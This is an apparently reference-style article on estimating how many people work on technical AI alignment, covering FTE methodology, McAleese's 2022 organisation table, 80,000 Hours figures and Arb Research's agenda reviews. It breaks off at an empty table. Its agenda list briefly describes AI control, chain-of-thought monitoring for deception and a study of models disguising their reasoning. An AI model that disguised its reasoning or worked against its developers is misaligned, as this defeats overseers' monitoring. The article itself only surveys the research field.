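# How many people work on technical AI alignment, and on which research agendas

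## What a count of alignment researchers measures

AI alignment research is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Since about 2017, researchers, forum writers and journalists have tried to count the people who do the technical part of it. They first estimated single totals, then the number of people at each organisation, and later the number working on each research agenda, meaning a body of work with a shared method, aim or group of people. The totals range from a few dozen to several thousand. The field's growth explains part of this range, and much of the rest comes from differences in which work the counters included and how they treated students, part-time staff and people with two affiliations.

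People usually count alignment researchers to judge how neglected the field is. Stephen McAleese, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), argued that one more person's work is worth more in an area where few people already work. His 2022 and 2025 counts cover "technical AI safety", a wider category than alignment. Most other counters use that category too.

### Where the field begins and ends

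Technical AI safety research is machine-learning, mathematical or conceptual work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Alignment research, strictly defined, is the part that tries to give a system the right aims. Building a monitor that catches a model sabotaging its task is safety research but not alignment research, because it doesn't change the model's aims. Few people who count researchers make this distinction. McAleese, for example, in 2022 treated "AI safety" and "AI alignment" as synonyms for work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI.

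Definitions of the field differ between authors. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the latest in a series of annual agenda reviews, defines it as technical work against large unintended harms from future AI systems, and excludes misuse, policy and automated cybersecurity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) is much broader. It covers risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and society's resilience to failures and misuse. A researcher who builds AI tools for patching software vulnerabilities would therefore be counted under the Singapore definition but not under Arb Research's.

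Whether to count post-training staff is a less obvious question, but it probably affects the totals more. Post-training is the work companies do to adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. Much of it consists of getting the model to follow instructions, which counts as alignment if the definition is read literally. Arb Research puts the number of people doing this work at more than 500 "in some sense". McAleese's 2025 total for all of technical AI safety, which is based on teams that work full time on safety, is about 600, so including every post-training engineer could nearly double it.

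Governance staff work on laws, standards, company policy and international agreements. People who estimate the field's size count them separately from technical researchers because they do a different kind of work and because it is harder to decide which work counts as governance. McAleese considered his technical estimate more accurate than his non-technical one because of this difficulty, though he had also put more effort into it. One reader's corrections to an early version of his 2022 post reduced the non-technical total from 93 to about 55. Because the two groups are counted separately, one employer can rightly appear in both tables, as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025).

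Six agendas recur in the counts. Arb Research describes most of them in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) or on its website.

- Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, to reverse-engineer it or to build tools that detect, say, a hidden goal.
- Evaluation researchers test whether a model has a given capability or tendency, such as the ability to complete long tasks alone.
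- Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems when human attention is scarce or the systems outperform their supervisors.
- AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers and design procedures that still extract useful work from it.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring researchers check the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer for signs of deception or cheating.
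- Agent foundations researchers develop mathematical and conceptual theory about goal-directed agents, in order to state the problem of alignment precisely.

These labels are loosely defined, and the agendas overlap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) includes two standard definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as using limited human oversight effectively to align a model in training, while Bowman and colleagues described it in 2022 as supervising systems that may exceed humans at most of the relevant skills. Work on cheaper human feedback for today's models fits the 2016 definition much better than the 2022 one. As an example of overlap, Arb Research lists a paper by Zolkowski and colleagues on whether models can disguise their reasoning under both AI control and chain-of-thought monitoring.

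### Heads, years and shares of a year

A headcount is the number of people who take part, however much of their time they give. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers make one FTE. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the common guide for national statistical offices that measure research, recommends collecting both figures. Counting only people whose main job is research understates the total effort, while counting everyone who does any research overstates it.

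The OECD defines a person's full-time equivalent (FTE) as the hours they actually spent on research in a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. A full-time employee who spends 40% of their time on research for half the year counts as 0.2 FTE. By convention, a person counts for at most 1 FTE a year, even if several laboratories list them. People below about 0.1 FTE, or 20 working days a year, should normally be left out of both the FTE total and the headcount.

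The same convention prevents double-counting among agendas. Let w(i,a) be the share of person i's year that goes to agenda a. Then

FTEs on agenda a = Σᵢ w(i,a), where Σₐ w(i,a) ≤ 1 for every person i.

A person's shares may add up to less than 1, because people also teach, manage, build products or work for only part of the year. Suppose A works full time on interpretability, B divides the year equally between interpretability and scalable oversight, and C is a fellow (someone on a temporary, usually mentored research placement) who spends 12 weeks on scalable oversight. C's share is 12/52, or about 0.23.

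| | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| FTEs | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.23 |
| Names listed | 2 | 2 | 4 |

There are three people here, making up about 2.23 FTEs, and a reviewer who lists them by agenda would have four entries. In any such count, the FTE total can't exceed the number of people, and the number of people can't exceed the number of entries, because each person adds at most 1 to the FTE total, exactly 1 to the headcount and at least 1 to the list of entries. A reviewer who took every entry for a full-time researcher would report 4 FTEs, nearly 80% too many.

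The rule works less well where agendas overlap. If B spends six months on a paper that belongs to both control and chain-of-thought monitoring, the half-year still counts once, and the counter has to divide it between the two agendas. Any division keeps the total right, but the figures for each agenda depend partly on a convention for splitting the time, so two careful counters may disagree about them.

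Headcounts also need a date. The OECD distinguishes the number of people at work on one day, the average number over a year, and the number who took part at any time in the year. It prefers the count on a given day and warns that the year's total is prone to double-counting. If C's placement runs from June to August, the headcount is three on 1 July and two on 1 December. The daily and yearly counts can differ greatly for temporary programmes. A programme with 25 places that ran four 12-week cohorts in succession would have 25 fellows on most days, 100 over the year, and about 23 FTEs. Each figure would be correct, but using 100 as the size of the workforce would overstate it by a factor of four.

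A count also depends on who qualifies as a researcher. The OECD classifies researchers by the work they do, not by job title, degree or seniority, and includes doctoral students who do research. McAleese likewise uses "researcher" for scientists, engineers and analysts. In 2022 he was less consistent about working time, writing both that he would count only people who work full time and that he was really counting full-time equivalents. A half-time researcher would be excluded under the first description but count as half under the second.

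### The evidence and its usual errors

There is no register of alignment researchers, so each count relies on a substitute. In 2022, McAleese ranked his sources from most to least reliable: organisations' pages listing their researchers, answers from people who work there, authors of publications and posts, and LinkedIn's employee counts.

Counts based on staff pages tend to be too high for universities and research centres, which list people generously. Readers of the 2022 post pointed out that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge named many affiliates, advisers and co-founders in connection with AI but only about three research staff. One of the five people on the relevant page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had already been counted at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. For large companies, counts are more likely to be too low. McAleese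 based his 2025 count for Google DeepMind partly on the company's published research agenda and outputs, and he conceded that this approach could miss large numbers of staff who work on safety only some of the time.

Counts based on professional profiles tend to be too high, because a company's employee count includes people who do no research and anyone can claim a speciality. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, lets researchers tag their own profiles. McAleese found about 45 profiles with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. He took the rise as evidence of growth, which it probably is, but some researchers may have added the tag without changing their work. All but about eight of the original 45 were already at an organisation on his list.

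The people involved are the best source on how they divide their time. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) gave a range of 1 to 10 FTEs for one entry, and a commenter who evidently knew the work put it at 2, averaged over the year. It is hard to predict whether an estimate will be too high or too low. Outsiders repeat hearsay, as when one of McAleese's readers gave the research group Epoch about three FTEs and another gave it at least five, and an organisation may have reasons to overstate its safety effort.

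A survey of researchers could in principle collect every w(i,a) directly. The OECD recommends direct collection, and statisticians commonly use surveys of working time to estimate FTEs at universities. For alignment, it is hard to know whom to survey. People outside the known networks never receive the form and others do not reply, so the raw total is too low unless the surveyor corrects for both. Individual answers may be too high, since respondents can overstate the time they spend on work they would like to be doing.

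Author lists usually overstate the number of full-time researchers, because one paper or post is enough to be listed. McAleese fitted a curve to half a year of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. In his fit, the number of people with x posts falls off as 1/x^2.3, which implies that about seven in ten authors posted only once in that period. Many authors also worked for employers already in his table. After a reader noticed that four or five of the year's most prominent posters were double-counted, McAleese checked every author by hand and counted about 80 additional people, including independents, students and fellows. But author lists also miss everyone whose work stays inside a company.

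A count depends as much on the search terms as on the authors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) includes explainability, formal verification and even "testing" among its keywords for AI safety. According to its *Methodology* page, Arb Research searched the titles and abstracts of preprints for "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and added the papers of about 120 known safety researchers along with forum posts and link collections. The broader keywords would catch an academic who proves properties of neural networks and never uses the word "safety", but the narrower search could easily miss them.

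### Counting by organisation and counting by agenda

For his organisation counts, McAleese listed organisations, estimated the number of researchers at each, and added up the estimates. An agenda count starts from a list of research agendas and estimates the FTEs on each, wherever the people work. With perfect data, the two totals would be equal because both sum the same grid of shares w(i,a), which has a row for each person and a column for each agenda. The organisation count adds up the rows, grouped by employer, and the agenda count adds up the columns. A difference between two real totals therefore comes from missing people, people counted more than once, inaccurate estimates or different definitions.

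Counting by organisation mostly avoids counting people twice, since most people have one main employer. But it leaves out independent researchers unless they get a separate row, and it misses any organisation the counter hasn't heard of. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought it omitted dozens of groups that do at least some safety work. An organisation count is also a poor guide to agendas. In 2025, McAleese gave each organisation a single category and put all of Anthropic under interpretability, although Arb Research lists separate Anthropic teams for interpretability, control, alignment evaluations and several other subjects.

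Counts by agenda can cover work on a subject across companies, universities and independent researchers, but they can include the same person more than once. Arb Research lets people and work appear under several agendas, which helps readers find relevant names but makes the FTE figures unsafe to add. A sum could count some people more than once, and it would leave out agendas that have no figure, such as character training. Arb also revises its list of agendas from year to year, so an agenda's estimate may change because the agenda was defined differently, not because people joined or left.

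The two methods also cover different periods. A staff page is closer to a count on one day. Arb Research's review covers outputs from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, and a list of names from a year's papers includes fellows who left in the spring and staff who arrived in the autumn. Comparing the two counts requires estimating how much of the year each person worked.

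## From informal guesses to the first table by organisation, 2017 to 2022

Most of the first totals to circulate were single round numbers that people mentioned in passing while arguing for something else. None was based on a list of organisations or agendas. McAleese collected these totals in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* before making his own count.

### The early totals

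The earliest year with an estimate is 2017, when the field had about 30 researchers according to Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. He gave this figure in a 2022 Twitter thread, so it is a recollection. For 2022, he estimated about 100 researchers, based on about 10 groups of about 10 each. He compared this with more than 100,000 AI capabilities researchers to argue that AI safety had not yet attracted enough people. The comparison depends on definitions as much as the total does. McAleese thought there were far fewer capabilities researchers, because he would count only people who push the state of the art forward.

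Todd soon dropped his estimate of 100. In October 2022 he commented under McAleese's post that he had written the thread off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth. By then he was using 300 for technical researchers, which he thought was more likely too high than too low. The field could hardly have tripled in one year, so most of the increase probably came from a more careful estimate.

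For 2020, McAleese cites a Vox article that put the number of people working full time on technical AI safety at about 50 worldwide. For 2021, he cites a figure of 450 people working on AI safety among the roughly 2,000 who were "highly engaged" in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The difference is probably due more to definitions than to growth, since "working on AI safety" can include policy staff, organisers and people who work on the subject only part time.

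The figure for 2021 has a clearer basis. In their annual slide deck, *State of AI Report*, the technology investors Hogarth and Benaich (2021) reported that fewer than 100 researchers worked on AI alignment at seven leading organisations. Their team collected the numbers itself, from companies and universities, and left out safety work on nearer-term problems. By their count, Anthropic had the largest share of its staff on alignment, at 42%. In the deck's summary, they reported fewer than 50 full-time safety researchers at the major AI labs.

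This is very probably the presentation that McAleese lists as estimating fewer than 100 people in technical alignment in 2021. His list omits that the estimate covered only seven organisations, so it appears to cover the whole field. Hogarth and Benaich described several smaller groups separately, including Redwood Research, which had 10 people, so the worldwide total could have been above 100 without contradicting their estimate.

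A year later, *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), which announced the next edition, contained a similar mistake. It gave an estimate of 300 safety researchers "working at large AI labs", compared with under 100 the year before. The slide in State of AI (2022) gives 300 as the number of researchers working full time on AI safety at any employer. The slide is much more plausible, because two weeks earlier McAleese had estimated that DeepMind and OpenAI each had 20 technical safety researchers and Anthropic had 15, or 55 in total. Anyone who relied on the announcement would think that safety teams at the large labs had tripled in a year, but the two numbers cover different employers and the earlier one covers only long-term alignment.

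McAleese also lists two forum posts from 2022 that estimate how many people worked full-time on technical safety, one at 100 to 200 and the other at about 150. He doesn't explain how the writers got these figures. Either would fit the 2021 count of seven organisations after adding independents, smaller groups and some growth, but nothing shows that the writers did a new count. He wrote that by September 2022 people generally accepted 100 as the right order of magnitude.

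### The 80,000 Hours estimate of 300

80,000 Hours produced the first widely read total based on a list of organisations. Its article on AI risk estimated that about 300 people worldwide were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500. Benjamin Hilton made the estimate in three to four hours, using AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety. For each organisation, he judged what proportion of the listed staff worked directly on the problem, then added up the results. About 200 of the 300 did technical research.

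AI Watch records positions, and working out how many people they represent takes a lot of judgement. The yearly table in a copy with entries into 2024 adds up to 9,061 positions. About two thirds, 6,172, have no known end date, which may mean that the person is still there or that nobody recorded the departure. One person can also hold many positions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, appears under 10 organisations, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom under seven. Adding up the names listed at each organisation would therefore count some people several times and include others who had left.

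The database also had gaps. A commenter under McAleese's post searched it in 2022 and could not find the independent researcher John Wentworth or several mentors from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. The company Conjecture and the non-profits Apart Research and Alignment Research Center seemed to be missing too, although the later copy of AI Watch does list the Alignment Research Center. Hilton knew that the errors ran in both directions, but his interval runs from a third of his estimate to five times it, which suggests that he worried more about missing people than about duplicates.

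The same commenter noticed that an official introduction to effective altruism, apparently by Todd, also gave a figure of about 300 and cited AI Watch among its sources. Two prominent estimates thus relied at least partly on the same database, so their agreement is weak evidence that either was right. They also covered different groups, since Todd's 300 were technical researchers while Hilton's 300 included about 100 people in strategy, governance and advocacy.

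### McAleese's table of September 2022

McAleese published his count on 28 September 2022. He gave each organisation's estimate a lower and an upper bound, meant as a 95% confidence interval, and rated his confidence in it. He preferred to use staff pages, and relied most on publications where he had no useful page. He ran a program to count distinct authors across DeepMind's safety-tagged papers. For OpenAI, he picked out the safety papers by hand and then counted their authors.

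After corrections, the technical table had 22 rows. These are the twelve largest, with the other ten added together.

| Row | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other (independents, students, fellows) | 80 | 15 | 150 | Medium |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (University of California, Berkeley) | 25 | 5 | 50 | Medium |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5 | 60 | Medium |
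| OpenAI | 20 | 5 | 50 | Medium |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5 | 40 | Low |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10 | 20 | High |
| Center for AI Safety | 10 | 5 | 14 | High |
| Fund for Alignment Research | 10 | 5 | 15 | High |
| GoodAI | 10 | 5 | 15 | High |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10 | 5 | 20 | High |
| Future of Humanity Institute (Oxford) | 10 | 5 | 30 | Medium |
| Conjecture | 10 | 5 | 20 | High |
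| Ten smaller rows | 45 | 24 | 74 | Mostly high |
| Total | 277 | 99 | 558 | Medium |

Three of the smaller rows are the research groups of individual academics (Sam Bowman, Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger), with 23 people in total. A parallel table for non-technical work listed 86 people, bringing the overall total to 363. McAleese rounded the figures to 300 technical, 100 non-technical and 400 overall.

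The table improved on a single guess because a reader who knew one organisation could correct its row. But the twelve rows that McAleese rated "high" in confidence add up to 86 people, less than a third of the total, and the most uncertain rows are mostly the largest. Six of the rows above have an estimate of exactly 10, which suggests that he was rounding to a likely size for a small research group.

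The estimate for OpenAI depends heavily on what counts as safety work. One reader doubted that the company had even 10 people working fully on long-term risks. A later commenter on the post reported that the Superalignment team had about 20 members and guessed that its predecessor had only 5 to 10. OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023 to work on aligning systems more capable than people. If the guess about its predecessor is right, the table's figure of 20 either includes researchers outside the main alignment team or is too high.

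Readers' corrections changed several rows within days. McAleese lowered his estimates for the Center for Human-Compatible AI from 30 to 25 and for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 15 to 10. He moved GoodAI, an AI company, from the non-technical table to the technical one after a reader found nothing about policy in its research plans. The move raised the technical total by 10 without adding anyone to the field. In December a reader asked about groups at Charles University in Prague and Carnegie Mellon, and in February 2023 McAleese added both, with a total of five researchers. The figure of 277 is therefore an estimate for late 2022 with some later additions.

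### How wide the range should be

McAleese got his range of 99 to 558 by separately adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. This treats the errors as if they all went in the same direction. The total would be as low as 99 only if every row were at its lower bound, with 5 researchers instead of 25 at the Berkeley centre, 5 instead of 20 at OpenAI, 15 instead of 80 in the "Other" row, and so on.

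If the errors in different rows were independent, overestimates would partly cancel underestimates, and the range for the total would be much narrower. Let dᵢ be the distance from the estimate in row i to its lower bound. For independent errors the squares add, so the distance for the total is

d = √(Σᵢ dᵢ²).

The squared distances from the estimates to their lower bounds sum to 5,416, and the square root is about 74. For the upper bounds, the sum is 9,485 and the root is about 97. The range is therefore 277 − 74 to 277 + 97, or about 203 to 374. Calculating the two sides separately is only an approximation, because in most rows the upper bound is further from the estimate than the lower bound is. A full calculation would probably put the middle of the range a little higher than 277.

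The "Other" row contributes most to this result, with 78% of the squared distances on the low side and 52% on the high side. A careful list of independents and students would have narrowed the range a lot, while an exact staff list from every small organisation in the table would have narrowed it very little. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the readers who suggested corrections, had already said in the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* that a better estimate of the number of independent researchers was important and tractable.

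The errors are not fully independent, however. A wrong guess about Redwood Research has no effect on the figure for Conjecture, but other errors come from a decision that the counter applies to every row. McAleese's definition rests on existential risk, and a stricter reading of it would exclude people who work on the faults of current models, lowering the figures for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several university groups. Including every doctoral student with a related thesis would raise all the university figures.

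A simple way to represent this is to suppose that every pair of rows has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The distance for the total becomes

d = √[(1 − ρ) Σᵢ dᵢ² + ρ (Σᵢ dᵢ)²].

| Correlation between rows | Range for the total |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 203–374 |
| 0.2 | 174–430 |
| 0.5 | 141–487 |
| 1 (McAleese's sum of bounds) | 99–558 |

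Nobody has measured the correlation between the errors, but even a modest correlation of 0.2 would make the range about 50% wider than if the errors were independent. A range of about 175 to 430 seems a fair reading of the table if its row bounds are sound and shared errors are moderate.

None of these ranges allows for organisations missing from the table. McAleese acknowledged that he had probably left some out and that the true figures could be higher.

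### Forum authors counted twice

The "Other" row was originally for the Alignment Forum, which McAleese listed as if it were an employer. He had written a program to collect the forum's posts and count their distinct authors. The figure in that row was apparently 50, since it remains in a second table that he never updated.

On 30 September 2022 Thomas Kwa objected in a comment on the post that most of these authors were not independent. He went through eight of that year's top posters. Paul Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Victoria Krakovna at DeepMind, and the pseudonymous "janus" at Conjecture. All four employers had their own rows in the technical table. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker listed in the non-technical table. Of the other three, one was independent, one worked at MATS, and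 Kwa did not know about the last. He added that MATS had had about six mentors and 31 fellows that summer, so giving the programme its own row would create more duplicates.

So at least half of Kwa's sample was already in the count. That proportion may not hold for the whole row, because the best-known authors are more likely than occasional ones to have a research job. But the error was in the method, and choosing a smaller number for the row could not fix it.

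Two days later McAleese reported that he had manually looked up every author from about the past six months. He merged the rows for independent researchers and others into one row of about 80 people who worked at none of the listed organisations. Removing the duplicates did not make the row smaller, and the new row covered more kinds of people, including master's and doctoral students and participants in the temporary programmes MATS and Refine.

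The post includes a curve of posts per author that allows a rough check on the 80. McAleese's curve starts from 80 people with exactly one post in six months and implies about 115 forum authors in all. If 80 of them were outside the listed organisations, they would make up about 70% of the total, which is possible if most occasional authors were students or independents. But McAleese also described the 80 as everyone who had posted in the period. If he meant that, the row would contain the whole forum, and Kwa's list shows that it shouldn't. It is unclear from the surviving description which reading is right.

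McAleese probably fixed the double-counting with the new row, since he had checked each name. The row was less useful for his aim of counting full-time equivalents, because the list of names included fellows on summer programmes. Its interval, 15 to 150, is wide enough to allow for that. The organisations in the other rows account for 197 researchers.

### The growth model

McAleese also wanted to know how fast the field was growing, but no earlier count was comparable with his. He built a history from the table instead. For each organisation he took the founding year and the staff in 2022, and assumed that the number of researchers had risen in a straight line from zero in the first to the current number in the second. If fᵢ is the founding year and nᵢ the number of researchers in 2022, then the total in year t is

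N(t) = Σᵢ nᵢ (t − fᵢ) / (2022 − fᵢ),

summed over the organisations founded before t. The model gives OpenAI, for instance, with 20 researchers in 2022 and a founding year of 2016, about 3.3 more each year and 10 in 2019.

He then fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals and found that the field had grown by about 28% a year since 2000, doubling every 2.8 years. If that growth continued, the roughly 200 researchers in 2022 would become 1,000 by 2028. He found that the number of organisations had grown by 14% a year, and he expected the 20 or so technical organisations to become 40 by 2029.

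The model's starting figure of 200 is lower than the table's total of 277. McAleese ran the model on an older version of the table, which had 50 forum authors instead of 80 "Other" researchers, lacked four of the later rows and totalled 237. The "about 200" probably leaves out 40 people at organisations founded in 2022, because the straight-line rule starts those organisations at zero in that year. Without them, the total is 197. In his conclusion, McAleese gave a slower forecast, from about 300 researchers in 2022 to 1,000 by 2030, which implies growth of only 16% a year.

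Applying the formula to his older table reproduces the historical figures on which the forecast is based, and these can be compared with the early guesses.

| Year | Researchers in the model | Other figure for that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 39 | About 30 (Todd, in 2022) |
| 2020 | 107 | About 50 (Vox) |
| 2021 | 137 | Fewer than 100 at seven organisations (Hogarth and Benaich) |
| 2022 | 197 | 277 (McAleese's final table) |

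The model's estimate for 2017 is close to Todd's recollection. Todd's figures of 30 researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022 imply growth of 27% a year, but Todd soon abandoned the 100, which weakens their support for the model. For 2020, the model estimates 107 researchers, about twice the 50 in the Vox article. The forum row accounts for 25 of the 107, and a journalist may well have left such people out, but the remaining 82 is still well above 50.

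Growth rates are meaningless when the start and end figures come from different counts. Growth from Todd's 30 in 2017 to McAleese's 277 in 2022 would be 56% a year, and growth from Vox's 50 in 2020 to the same 277 would mean the field more than doubled each year. Much of that apparent growth consists of independents, students and small groups that the earlier estimates probably missed. The model at least avoids this problem by using one definition throughout.

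The only real data in the estimate are staff numbers for 2022 and founding years. Some of the founding years were rough guesses, though McAleese said that the result hardly depended on them. The straight-line rule assumes that each organisation adds staff at a constant rate, so any acceleration in the total has to come from new organisations. A company's founding year is also a poor guide to when it began safety research. For example, the estimate starts adding DeepMind's 20 researchers in 2012, regardless of what the company was doing about safety then.

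Movement between organisations causes another error. Hogarth and Benaich reported in 2021 that many of OpenAI's leading researchers had left to start Anthropic, that Christiano had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, and that Buck Shlegeris had left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to start Redwood Research. In the model, OpenAI and the institute grow steadily through these departures. If they had more safety researchers before the departures than the model's straight line shows, the model understates the earlier totals and overstates the growth. Omitting organisations that closed before 2022 has the same effect.

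Publication counts suggest faster growth than the model does. A commenter under the post cited a study that found fewer than 20 new Alignment Forum posts and alignment preprints in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. A twentyfold rise in five years is about 82% a year, while the number of researchers in the model rises only fivefold. However, forum posts rose much faster than preprints, and the forum opened only in 2018 according to McAleese's table, so part of the rise reflects a new place to publish.

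The forecast for 2028 therefore relies on reconstructed past figures and on the assumption that new organisations would keep appearing at the same rate. McAleese expected this because he thought funding would grow, more capable AI would attract interest, and future systems would be easier to study as they came to resemble existing ones. His 2025 count of about 600 was well above the 420 or so that this curve gives for that year.

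### How the total became 400

In December 2022, Hilton raised the 80,000 Hours estimate from 300 to 400 full-time equivalents and explained the change a month later in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023). The new 90% interval ran from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of the people did technical research, so the technical estimate rose from about 200 to about 300, while the estimate for everyone else stayed at about 100. Hilton wrote that the new figure was meant as an improved estimate and did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers.

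His rules were stricter than those of most earlier totals. 80,000 Hours left out people who were still training for the field and counted only time spent on potentially existential risks. It excluded engineers who build AI systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use those systems. It also excluded indirect work, such as improving institutions or preventing wars between great powers.

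Hilton then made three estimates. The first came from AI Watch, as before. The second adapted a count by Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research. Leech's count included a share of academic computer science, and Hilton added related academic work in other fields. The third used McAleese's table with a few organisations reclassified.

| Basis | Technical FTEs | 90% interval | Governance and strategy FTEs | 90% interval |
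|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 76–536 | 151 | 51–359 |
| Leech's count, adapted | 580 | 125–1,848 | 100 | 48–268 |
| McAleese's table, adapted | 267 | 110–552 | 81 | 36–193 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | | 107 | |

80,000 Hours combined the three estimates using a geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which is less affected by one very high estimate than an ordinary average is. The last row of the table repeats that calculation. The two means add up to 419, of which 74% is technical, close to the published figures of 400 and three quarters.

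The result depends heavily on academia. Without the estimate based on Leech's count, the technical figure would be 229 and the total about 340. Most of that difference comes from researchers whom lists of organisations tend to miss because they work at universities and safety is only part of their work.

The three estimates are not independent, because they cover many of the same organisations. A mistake about the size of a well-known group could therefore affect all three. Hilton's interval for the McAleese version, 110 to 552, is close to McAleese's own 99 to 558, which suggests that Hilton adopted the summed bounds and their assumption that all the errors run in the same direction.

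80,000 Hours also estimated the number of people in complementary roles, such as support staff. Hilton compared the numbers of researchers and staff at organisations where AI Watch had enough data, and scaled up. He arrived at about 770, with an interval from 2 to 2,357, which is too wide to be of much use. Someone counting everyone employed in the field, not only those doing the work directly, could still have quoted about 1,200 from the same article.

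Hilton spent about two days on the revision and thought that more work would not change what a reader should do, since 300 and 400 both describe a very neglected field. A commenter similarly suggested that at least a few thousand full-time equivalents would be needed, judging by the resources put into comparable problems in the past. That seems right for deciding whether to enter the field, but the difference matters for measuring growth, because a change in method that shifts the estimate by a third is as large as a year's real change at the rate in McAleese's model.

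By early 2023 there were two estimates of about 400: McAleese's 363, rounded up, and Hilton's 419. McAleese's table was one of Hilton's three inputs, so the estimates were not independent. Both also included about 100 people outside technical research, so 400 was the wrong figure for alignment researchers alone.

The figure was soon misdated as well. In March 2024 a forum user, Vaipan, asked what had happened to the claim that only 400 people worked in AI safety and governance, which Vaipan dated to 2020. McAleese replied that he had made the estimate in 2022 and suggested updating it with his growth rate of 28% a year. At that rate, 400 would grow to about 580 in a year and a half. He had derived the rate for technical researchers but was now applying it to governance workers too. He suspected that the true number could be much higher, because academia had probably grown faster than the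 new organisations on his list.

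## The first estimates for each research agenda, 2023 and 2024

By early 2023 there were several estimates of the field's total size, but none showed how many people worked on interpretability, oversight or theory. Gavin Leech and his co-authors at Arb Research published the first estimates for each agenda in November 2023 and revised them at the end of 2024.

### Aschenbrenner's comparison of March 2023

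Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (29 March 2023) that far fewer people were working on alignment than outsiders supposed. He compared about 300 alignment researchers with at least 100,000 machine learning researchers overall, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300.

Aschenbrenner had not counted either group himself. He took the 300 from "a recent post" and found it plausible "if we're counting generously". The post's figure was for technical AI safety researchers, whom he called "alignment researchers" in his opening summary. It matches McAleese's rounded technical total from six months earlier and the technical part of Hilton's 400, so it adds no independent evidence. Aschenbrenner inferred the 100,000 from the 30,000 people who attended the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. Some attendees do no research and many researchers skip any given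 conference, so the true ratio could easily be several times higher or lower.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives a figure for only one company, OpenAI. Aschenbrenner estimated that about 7 of its roughly 400 staff, just under 2%, were researchers on its scalable alignment team, which worked on aligning systems too capable for people to supervise. He cited no source for the 7. McAleese reached his figure of 20 for OpenAI in 2022 by counting authors, who may not all have belonged to one team.

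A commenter on *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* wanted the same figure for every laboratory. After seeing Hilton's rough guesses of the share of staff at each organisation, the commenter proposed asking the companies directly and publishing their answers.

Aschenbrenner also discussed the main lines of research: Paul Christiano's theoretical work, interpretability, training on human feedback, scalable oversight, and the abstract theory done by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar independent researchers. He thought these covered a good majority of the work but gave no number for any of them. He classed the Alignment Research Center's evaluations of models as governance, reasoning that they gain time without solving the technical problem. Later that year, Leech and his co-authors counted evaluations as technical work, and these became one of their largest entries.

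### How Leech and his co-authors made an entry

Leech started *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) because nobody can improve how a field divides its effort without knowing the current division, and most maps of alignment research were out of date. He wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. The review was meant as an index for people who wondered what had become of an idea, who else was working on it, or roughly how many people were.

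Leech had wanted to cover only alignment, but others pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including evaluations and the less ambitious kinds of interpretability, so he widened the scope to technical safety. He included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. Each entry had a one-sentence summary, a "theory of change" for how the work might reduce risk, some names, an estimate of FTEs, recent outputs, critiques, funders and resources. The information came from public documents or private correspondence, and Leech expected the review to contain more than ten errors.

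The second review, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, started from the 2023 list. The reviewers moved agendas with no public output to a separate section, collected every post on the Alignment Forum and read the top 100, and searched preprints and conference papers for work that had not appeared on the forums. They used only public information and spent about an hour on each entry. About 60 entries had a field for FTEs, so the whole review took perhaps 60 hours, and estimating staff was one of many tasks in that time.

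Neither review defined its FTE (full-time equivalent) field. The 2023 review called its figures "full time employee estimates", which would exclude part-time staff, but it listed 2.5 for one Redwood Research project. For EleutherAI, an open-source research group, it listed about 12 FTEs and about 50 part-time volunteers, without converting the volunteers into FTEs. The 2024 review has an entry of 0.5, which makes sense only as a share of someone's time. The figures are best read as rough counts of the people working mainly on each agenda, with fractions where a reviewer knew that someone worked on it part-time.

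### The estimates

These twelve agendas appear in both years. The question marks are the reviewers' own.

| Agenda | What the researchers do | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
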